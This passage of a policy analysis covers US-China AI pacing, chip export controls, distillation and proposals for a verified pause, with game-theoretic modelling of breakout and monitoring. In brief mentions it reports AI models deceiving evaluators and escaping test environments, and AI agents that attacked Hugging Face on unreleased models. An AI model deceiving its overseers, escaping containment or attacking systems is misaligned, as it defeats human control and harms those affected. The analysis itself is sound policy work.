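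The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei's September essay called both for a slower pace and for keeping advanced chips from China. On 14 September a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about the calls to slow down and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. The ministry's spokesman said that threat narratives and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that the spokesman was replying to Amodei's framing and took no position on any particular way of slowing down.

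Chinese positions on AI risks have moved closer to American ones. A government standards committee has published a nonbinding safety framework that names recursive self-improvement, models that deceive evaluators and models that escape test environments as risks. China's binding rules mostly apply when a company offers a service to the public. Regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but no outside evaluator has a right to follow a model's development. A pacing agreement that covered training would therefore require new measures from both China and the United States.

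The nearest thing to a Chinese offer came from the state broadcaster, CCTV, in a post that analysts read as Beijing's terms for the September talks. It set two conditions:

1. The parties must distinguish a genuine security threat from mere technological competition.
2. The United States must first prove that any rules apply equally to its own companies.

The Center for American Progress also quotes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. The proposal is vague, but it is closer to a capability limit than anything the two governments have agreed to. The think tank argues that the United States has already partly met the second condition, because state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and Illinois will require outside audits of frontier models from 2028. It wanted the September talks to define a threat serious enough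 to justify slowing down. The announcement that followed included a channel and a date for more talks, but no such definition.

### Chip controls as a bargaining chip

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" and to trade it for Chinese agreement to a mutual slowdown. Chip controls are an obvious way to throttle a country with too little computing power. NATO's double-track offer of 1979 was comparable, although NATO threatened to add weapons of its own, while this threat would restrict the other side's build-up.

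The American government has not offered this trade. In November officials tightened the controls and said they were not up for negotiation. Sullivan takes the same view, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). Washington cannot trade a control it will never lift for a Chinese concession, just as it got nothing from Moscow for MIRVs once Nixon had decided to keep them. Such a control may still be worth having if the aim is to stay ahead rather than to reach a deal.

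Washington has used the controls as bargaining chips, but in trade negotiations, where it accepted weaker enforcement partly to keep rare earths flowing. A pacing agreement would have to compete for the same concessions with tariffs, minerals and farm exports, which have organised interests behind them.

It is also uncertain how much throttling would slow Chinese AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail to do so, partly because smugglers get around them. A Hindustan Times opinion column, *The Jensen Huang Panic*, cites a Reuters report that tighter controls on chips and on copying American models were slowing Chinese progress within weeks. The report is weak evidence because companies can keep using the chips they already have, and a few weeks is too short to show an effect on the next generation of models.

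China would have trouble relying on an American promise to lift the controls. The United States has already reversed its policy on the H200 once, and Congress is considering a bill that would give each chamber 30 days to review and possibly block licences for advanced chips. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* predicts that lawmakers will add further controls to the annual defence bill. Iran had the same worry about American promises in 2022. The United States could reduce this problem by delivering chips in instalments as China complied, the way it released Iran's frozen oil money in 2013, but it could not recall chips it had already delivered.

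Amodei wants coordination without this trade. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he would deny China advanced chips, crack down on smuggling and stop unauthorised copying of American models, so that democracies keep a lead "as large as possible". Anthropic argues in its scenarios for 2028 that a commanding lead would avoid a destabilising "neck-and-neck" race. The plan is coherent as a way to restrain American companies, because a large lead would give them time to slow down without being overtaken. But it is a poor offer to China, which would have to slow down and remain behind, and Beijing would refuse it if Salib is right.

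### What an American slowdown would do to China

Bessent assumes that China would keep advancing if the United States slowed. ChinaTalk's analysis disputes this, arguing that much of China's progress depends on following American companies. It calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader.

One form of it is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Chinese companies can also adopt methods that American laboratories have proved, and buy training materials for much less a few months after they first appear. Some may steal secrets. The gain is hard to measure, but ChinaTalk starts from an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Based on how capability has risen with computing power in the past, IFP estimates that 16 times as much computing power should give American laboratories a lead of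 about 13 months, and that distillation closes about half of that lead, or 6.5 months. There is little evidence for the second figure. It includes distillation experiments with R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

ChinaTalk judges that the other forms of drafting add a little more. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. *America First*, a newsletter essay, uses another researcher's rough estimate for Kimi K3 to reach a similar conclusion, that pacing American models would probably slow open models elsewhere too.

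The estimate also suggests how much of its lead the United States would lose by limiting its own computing power. If capability rises by equal steps each time computing power doubles, a 16-fold advantage is four doublings, each worth about 3.25 months. The table applies this to cuts in American computing power. It covers two cases for drafting, because nobody knows whether its benefit would stay fixed or shrink as the American lead narrowed.

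| American laboratories give up | Remaining advantage in computing power | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting is worth 6.5 months | Lead if drafting recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| half | 8 times | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| three-quarters | 4 times | 6.5 months | none | 3.25 months |

These figures support ChinaTalk's view that limits on computing power would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it, at least for cuts of up to half. They rest on the assumptions that China's computing power does not grow relative to America's and that a month of lead always has the same value. If AI research is speeding up as much as METR's study of Anthropic suggests, a seven-month lead now represents more progress than it did a year ago, and the United States would give up more with each month it lost.

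ChinaTalk also considers a rule that makes companies hold finished models back for longer before release. If following American models saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies delay each release by six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the American lead might hardly change. But the rule would not slow capability growth inside the companies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running on unreleased models, so a release delay alone would not have prevented the incident.

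The argument holds for a slowdown but not for a long halt. If American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese companies could keep learning from the models already released. By ChinaTalk's figures, they would catch up in 7 to 14 months, depending on how much the existing models still helped. They would then take the lead, though they would probably advance more slowly than they do now because they would have nobody to follow.

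Another difficulty is that American companies are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence shows that copiers obtain 90 to 99 per cent less data because of its defences. OpenAI says its testers' success rate in extracting hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. Both companies' figures are self-reported and may overstate the effect. Resellers in China still provide access to Claude through foreign accounts, and a model's visible actions, such as editing files and running tests, can be useful training data even if its reasoning stays hidden. Anthropic reported in September that Alibaba had collected 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models in a single campaign.

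If the defences do work, the American lead should grow towards 13 months. But Chinese progress would then depend much less on American progress, so slowing American companies would do less to slow Chinese ones. The United States would have more time to be cautious, but it would also need an agreement more if it wanted China to be cautious as well.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without waiting for China. The estimate is good enough to weaken Bessent's claim that pausing is impossible, though he is right that a pause with no end date is. The figure for distillation is probably the weakest part of the estimate, because little evidence supports it. Chinese developers have made important advances in using computing power efficiently, and they may be keeping up that way rather than through distillation. ChinaTalk doubts this, because American laboratories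 benefit from those advances too, and laboratories with more computing power can run more experiments and should find such improvements faster.

### Does an American lead make agreement more likely?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the size of the United States' current lead complicates any talks on cooperation, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A limit would require China to stop while it still hopes to catch up.

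The earlier cases mostly support his view. The Soviet Union rejected a freeze on launchers in 1964, when it was far behind, and Kosygin put off arms talks in 1967 while his country was building towards parity. It accepted a freeze in 1972, when it had more launchers than the United States. The main exception is Japan, which could not afford the naval race and accepted a lower ratio in 1922 in return for the freeze on Pacific fortifications. A party that is behind will apparently sign if it has given up hope of catching up and the terms make it safer to be behind.

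Some Chinese developers seem to have reached the first of these points, judging by the remarks Remler describes, but their government does not behave as if it has. It has discouraged purchases of the H200 to develop Chinese chips, which makes sense only if it expects the competition to last for years. A larger American lead might change this calculation, as Anthropic and Salib expect in different ways, or it might prompt Beijing to spend more.

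A larger lead also gives Washington less reason to negotiate. Trump said in November that the United States was leading "by quite a bit", and Bessent called that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Remler worries about holding talks while China is behind, because he thinks Beijing used its weaker position in past trade negotiations to win concessions that the United States later regretted. If officials expect this to happen again, a lead makes them more cautious about signing, even when it improves their bargaining position.

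Which country is likely to object to a limit depends on the limit's form. A standstill on both countries' best models would leave China about seven months behind for as long as it lasted, a permanent second place that Salib expects China to refuse. A common ceiling just above the best American model would let China catch up within about 7 to 14 months, ending the lead that Amodei and the administration want to keep. Further American scaling raises that ceiling but doesn't make a standstill more acceptable to China or a common ceiling more acceptable to the United States.

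A compromise might follow the exchange of 1922 and give China something other than parity. China could accept a lower position for a fixed period in return for a reliable supply of chips, or the two sides could agree to a common ceiling that China would reach later, with controls lifted in stages. Either would require the United States to negotiate over its chip controls. Loosening them will also be worth less to China as its own chips improve. Bessent thinks those chips are probably many years behind, so the United States may have some time to decide. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

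## Proposals for a verified AI pause, and what growing compute does to them

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly proposed a cap on frontier AI, but researchers outside government have drafted proposals for one. Two of the most detailed are a treaty text from November 2025 and a plan from July 2026. Both aim to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every kind of thinking, while letting companies keep making and installing AI chips under inspection. Modeling from November 2026 suggests that this growth in compute would make a pause steadily harder to police, even if neither side cheated.

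### The draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt that could last for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. The United States and China would lead a coalition and govern the treaty through an Executive Council, which other states could join. The main limits would be on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

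| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | unrestricted |
| More than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, in one place | allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to check | banned |

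(The H100 is an Nvidia chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

Some developers had already trained models above the top threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times that many operations to train its R1 model. The treaty can set such a low limit because it bans new training runs but leaves existing models in use, so governments would not have to take products off the market.

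A limit on operations weakens as algorithms improve. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls each year to about a third of the previous year's figure. To keep the same control over what people could build, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to about five after one year and two after two years. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which is the main reason the treaty also restricts research.

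The treaty proposal calls for governments to act before developers train dangerous models. Until then, controlling training is enough. Once a model can do serious harm just by running, inspectors also have to control how people use it, which is much more intrusive. The United States and the Soviet Union missed a similar chance to act early when they let tests of multiple-warhead missiles go ahead.

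Because the treaty lets the chips remain, a country that abandoned it could quickly start training a forbidden model. If the parties dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, that country might need a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against dismantling them to preserve the benefits of current AI, and rely on inspection and enforcement instead.

They admit that governments do not yet want such a treaty, so they also propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. This is more realistic, but companies could keep scaling during the early stages. By the time the limits took effect, models might be capable enough to need the more intrusive controls.

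### Plan A

The AI Futures Project released its plan, Plan A, on 9 July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan's six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The project's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a forecast. The plan is a year-by-year story in which the American government makes good decisions and other countries pursue their own interests.

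| | What happens in Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2029 | the United States and China agree to avoid a race to superintelligence |
| Early 2030s | companies train better models in audited data centres, under a ceiling that both countries raise together |
| 2035 | both countries pause at about the level of the best human experts |
| 2040 | development restarts |

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains how its inspections would work. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones through sales records and electricity use, and move them to data centres that each side could audit. According to the plan, this would account for an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and a country that hid the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them.

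*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, puts the initial cost of the monitoring hardware at several billion dollars. The hardware would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Alexander thinks the technology would take one or two years to develop.

Unlike the draft treaty, Plan A allows several years of further scaling after the parties sign. This reflects a concern that a deal that moves too slowly will collapse before anyone has used the time well. Alexander cites the 2015 agreement with Iran, which the United States left after less than three years. The plan therefore uses the pause to have AI systems at the level of top experts work on making more powerful ones safe.

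A moving ceiling requires the two governments to decide repeatedly how far to raise it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how each side would see the other's compute but includes no procedure for making decisions. This gap is serious because each increase would require a new negotiation between parties that were still adding compute.

### What inspectors could and could not check

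Large training runs are the easiest part to monitor because they need thousands of expensive chips, which only a few factories can make. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two ways to confirm where the chips are. Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately if governments let them in. Alternatively, engineers could build a mechanism into each chip that reports its location remotely. Inspectors would then need to tell whether the chips were training a new model or only running an old one, which for now probably requires them to be on site.

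A developer could try to avoid inspection by spreading a training run across many small sites. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful run of this kind has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. It also cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which would be very hard to use secretly.

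Research on algorithms is much harder to detect. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers worked out about half of these methods with fewer than eight H100s or their equivalent. That is less than half the computing power the draft treaty would let anyone keep outside monitored sites, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every such cluster.

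Small experiments are not always enough, though. Many ideas that work on a few chips fail in large models, and some of the most important advances help much more at large scale. A secret group would therefore have to risk a larger test or accept not knowing which of its ideas worked.

Scher lists 28 measures, in four groups, that could help governments check compliance with research restrictions or make violations less likely. Examples from each group are below.

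| Target | Examples |
|---|---|
| Secret projects | rewards for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants |
| Known AI companies | resident auditors, automated review of code, registration of research plans |
| Declared chips | checks for new training methods, hardware that runs only approved models |
| The spread of dangerous tools | preventing the development or spread of AI that can do AI research |

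Some of these measures have worked elsewhere. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Others have not really been tested. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand short-notice inspections anywhere in another member's territory, but none has ever done so.

Monitoring people is practical because perhaps only tens of thousands can advance frontier AI. Scher guesses that making the work illegal would cut it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. This approach depends on humans doing the research. If AI systems take it over, anyone with a capable model could run many copies, and small models might fit on home computers. Governments might find it easier to justify close monitoring of machines than of people, but they would first have to find the machines.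 Further scaling before an agreement could therefore make monitoring people, one of the main verification methods, much less useful.

Plan A would make AI research public so that everyone could follow it. *Total research transparency would be nice* supports this as a way to learn which methods are dangerous and stop using them. A critic in the discussion of *AI 2040* would rather stop researchers from sharing advances, because publication speeds up the field. Kokotajlo replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Neither openness nor secrecy solves a problem that another participant pointed out: if both governments learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, either could run it secretly on hidden chips.

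Some preparation does not need an agreement. IFP, the Washington think tank, recommends building a data centre designed to be fully verifiable and funding research on verification. It also wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor other countries' compute without their cooperation, as satellites were used to monitor missile silos.

### When a pause should end

The parties would also have to agree on when to lift the limits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) rates possible conditions for an agreement between China and the NATO countries that caps training compute. The ratings are Finke's own judgements.

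| Condition for relaxing the limit | Tracks the real danger | Easy to verify | Leaves states free to leave | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | medium | high | low | medium |
| Fixed end date | low | high | medium | high |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | low | low | high | medium |
| No serious AI incidents | medium | high | medium | low |
| A single global AI project | medium | high | low | low |
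| Progress in safety and preparedness | high | medium | medium | low |
| Conditions that the parties set later | not rated | not rated | high | medium |

A fixed end date is simple, but developers can buy chips and plan training runs for when the agreement lapses. Parties can also exploit a known start date, as the nuclear powers did in 1958 when they rushed to test before a moratorium. Progress in safety is a better reason to relax a limit, but governments would disagree about how much is enough.

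Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw at four months' notice, compared with two years under the Washington naval treaty. Finke chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members would have time to react if an outsider started one. The shortest planned build time for a one-gigawatt centre is 12 months.

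### How long a pause could hold

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long two rival countries would keep to a pause as their compute grew. Gan assumes that one country is six months ahead of the other. Both stop improving their models but continue safety research, and their compute keeps doubling every six months.

If the follower secretly resumes, it advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's methods. Let a be the speed of its own research, G the gap in capability, and δ the share of the gap that learning closes each month. If a stays constant, the follower catches up in

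T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a).

Learning from the leader helps a follower less as the gap closes, so catching up takes longer than the original lead. In the full model, where research also speeds up, a follower takes 12 months to close a six-month lead. The leader has that long to respond, because a follower that gets ahead has escaped the agreement. Whether cheating is worthwhile then depends on four payoffs.

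| A country's outcome | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout: it advances and its rival does not respond in time | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Cooperation: both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Race: both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting: it pauses while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The first number in each calculation is the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe. Survival is worth 1, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries share equally unless one breaks out. The last number is the cost of development or of pausing. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries would race.

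Suppose that monitoring would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month, and that the response window is w months. The chance of finding nothing in time is e^(−mw). A cheater gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time and 1.0 if its rival does and restarts the race. Cooperation is at least as good as cheating if

2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw), which means m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w, or about 0.383/w.

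Monitoring costs each country 27m, where m is the number of findings a month. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27 findings a month, or one every 18 months. Dividing 0.383 by this maximum gives a critical window of 6.89 months. If the actual window is shorter than this, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth.

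The window shrinks because the follower's compute keeps growing while the leader's models stand still.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Longest average time between findings that still deters cheating (months) | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Better than a race (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 31.3 | 1.64 | yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 26.8 | 1.49 | yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22.5 | 1.30 | yes |
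| 18 | 7.1 | 18.5 | 1.04 | yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15.0 | 0.70 | no |

Cooperation remains worthwhile until month 18.9, but Plan A's pause would last more than three times as long. An inspector who looked only at the two countries' models would see nothing change during this time. The interim agreement with Iran avoided a similar problem by freezing the number of centrifuges as well as the enrichment level.

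The date depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the model | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | the pause cannot start |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

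(The example assumes a 36-month pause. After month 31.8 the follower could not catch up before the scheduled restart, so the calculation no longer applies.)

Shared safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer without making a breakout more attractive. In the example, it cuts the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 per cent to 6.8 per cent, which lowers the critical window to 5.44 months.

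### Limits of the model

The minimum monitoring in Gan's example has only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheater in time. That is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that cheated would still succeed about two times in three. Even the most monitoring the countries would pay for at the start would miss about half of all attempts. A government that cared more about control, or was more confident in its secrecy, might take the risk.

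Gan chose illustrative values for the payoffs and the cost of monitoring. The lead, the catch-up time and the speed of development come from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and the growth of compute is also an assumption. In the model, being overtaken is decisive, but in the same scenario a leader that waited the full 36 months would still reach the most advanced AI first. The calculation therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

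The results depend heavily on the assumed risks. Under the scenario's own figures, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent in a race and 2.3 per cent with a 36-month pause. A leader that caught its rival cheating would at first prefer to keep waiting rather than restart the race, so its rival would not believe its threat to respond. After 6.1 months, safety research would have made a race safe enough for the threat to be believable. Cooperation would then be worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

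The model also leaves out the risk that inspections will reveal other secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. If Plan A's cost estimates are roughly right, the equipment is cheap, and this risk may matter more than the expense. The model's dates are therefore much less reliable than the direction of the effect. The window shrank in every variation in which the rival had one to begin with.

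### What delay before signing would do

Gan models a pause already in force, so applying the result to growth during negotiations is an inference. Compute grows in both cases, but capability stands still during a pause and grows during talks. In Gan's formula, the time a follower needs to catch up without learning from the leader depends only on how many months behind it is and how its compute compares with the leader's. If neither changes during the talks, the follower needs as long to catch up at the end as at the beginning.

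Delay shortens the time a follower needs to catch up if the follower gains compute relative to the leader. In Gan's example, a follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either country would pay for. By the same formula, a follower with half the leader's compute needs 6 months, and one with a quarter needs about 8. Chinese laboratories have about a sixteenth as much compute as American ones, so a pause would be easier to sustain now than after several years of successful Chinese chip-making.

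This gives the United States a reason to build more data centres during talks, because a larger compute advantage would give it more time to respond to a Chinese breakout. But the same advantage would give China less time to respond to an American breakout, and China would also have to sign the agreement.

Delay can also shorten the window by bringing both countries closer to a decisive capability. Suppose that they are equal, and that a breakout succeeds only when one of them reaches AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's scenario, getting there at full speed takes 18 months from the point where AI can automate programming. If talks start at that point and both countries race until they sign, the window at signing is whatever remains of the 18 months. Gan's figures for equal countries then give these results:

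| Months of racing during talks | Response window at signing (months) | How long the pause stays worthwhile (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 22.8 |
| 6 | 12 | 12.4 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 6 | cannot start |

Six months of talks shorten the workable pause by more than ten months, and a year of talks rules it out. Talks that finished before AI could automate programming would shorten the pause less.

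The calculation also assumes that monitoring does not improve during the talks. If engineers halved its cost over a year of talks, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months, and the deal in the last row could start and last about 11 months.

### Would a restart be abrupt?

If compute keeps growing during a pause, developers will have far more of it when the pause ends. AI researchers call this surplus an overhang. Critics of pauses worry that developers would use it all at once, causing capability to jump after standing still for years.

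Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute. If compute doubles every six months, it grows 64-fold in three years, making research eight times as fast. Development that would have taken 18 months without a pause would then take 3.6 months after one, which is less than the four months' notice that Finke recommends for withdrawal. If compute doubled only once a year, development would take about 7.5 months.

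The argument for pausing anyway is that safety research continues during the pause. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80 per cent in a race to 27 per cent with a 12-month pause and 7 per cent with a 24-month one, despite the faster restart. But these figures assume that the first country to reach the most advanced AI can end the danger from the other country's AI. If it cannot, the chance after a 24-month pause is still 79 per cent. The model also assigns the same basic danger to a given capability gain whether it takes a day or a month, so it leaves out much of what worries people about an abrupt restart, such as having no time to notice a problem in one model before training the next.

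If the agreement survived, the parties could restart gradually by raising a common ceiling in steps. The overhang is most dangerous if the agreement collapses. Plan A would address this by making the new compute easy to destroy, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Each side could hold a kill switch for data centres that the other built after the deal. The two sides could also build these data centres in third countries, with American centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that destroying them would be less likely to start a war. This might work, but a country could also use a kill switch to disable its rival's data centres just before its own breakout.

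In the discussion of *AI 2040*, someone who had worked on the project suggested limiting the supply of chips instead and letting algorithms improve slowly. He thought this could often gain 15 to 30 years. It would prevent most of the overhang, and a sudden advance in algorithms would do less harm because fewer chips would be available to exploit it. But it would sacrifice much of the economic growth that is meant to make Plan A's deal attractive.

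### What to freeze, and from what date

The proposals suggest three kinds of freeze, and each leaves a different route for further progress.

| What the parties freeze | What can still grow | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | compute | the response window shrinks, and capability is hard to measure |
| Compute | algorithms | better methods get more from the same chips |
| Both | secret research on small clusters | the highest cost and the most intrusive inspections |

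A capability limit addresses the danger most directly, but Finke notes that nobody has defined capability levels that a determined developer could not get around. A compute limit is easier to check because inspectors can count chips, but it becomes less effective each year as algorithms improve. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations will achieve after three years what took 27 times as many operations at the start.

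Freezing both capability and compute would last longest. For two equal countries in Gan's model, where a 12-month lead is decisive, a freeze on capability alone is worthwhile until month 12.4. If the parties also slowed compute growth to one doubling a year, the freeze would remain worthwhile until about month 22, by Gan's formula. If compute did not grow at all, the window would stay at 12 months unless secret improvements in algorithms shortened it.

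A freeze on compute would need a rule for chips that companies had ordered but not installed. If the limit were set at what they owned or had on order at signing, companies would have a reason to order more during the talks. The parties could avoid this by basing the limit on a date that had already passed, as Hughes did with warships. Sales records would show roughly who had which chips on that date. Later chips could stay switched off or go to data centres that the other side could disable.

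An earlier baseline date works less well for limiting capability. The parties could agree not to use models trained after that date, but researchers would remember the methods, as Iran's engineers did. The case for an early baseline is therefore strongest for compute.

China would probably object, because a past date would also preserve America's 16-fold advantage. The parties could let China add chips up to an agreed share of the American total, but each increase would give the United States less time to respond to a breakout. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, a follower six months behind with a quarter of the leader's compute is slow enough for a pause to start, but one with half is too fast. If monitoring cost half as much, even a follower with equal compute would be slow enough. Cheaper monitoring would therefore allow a more equal deal, which China is more likely to accept.
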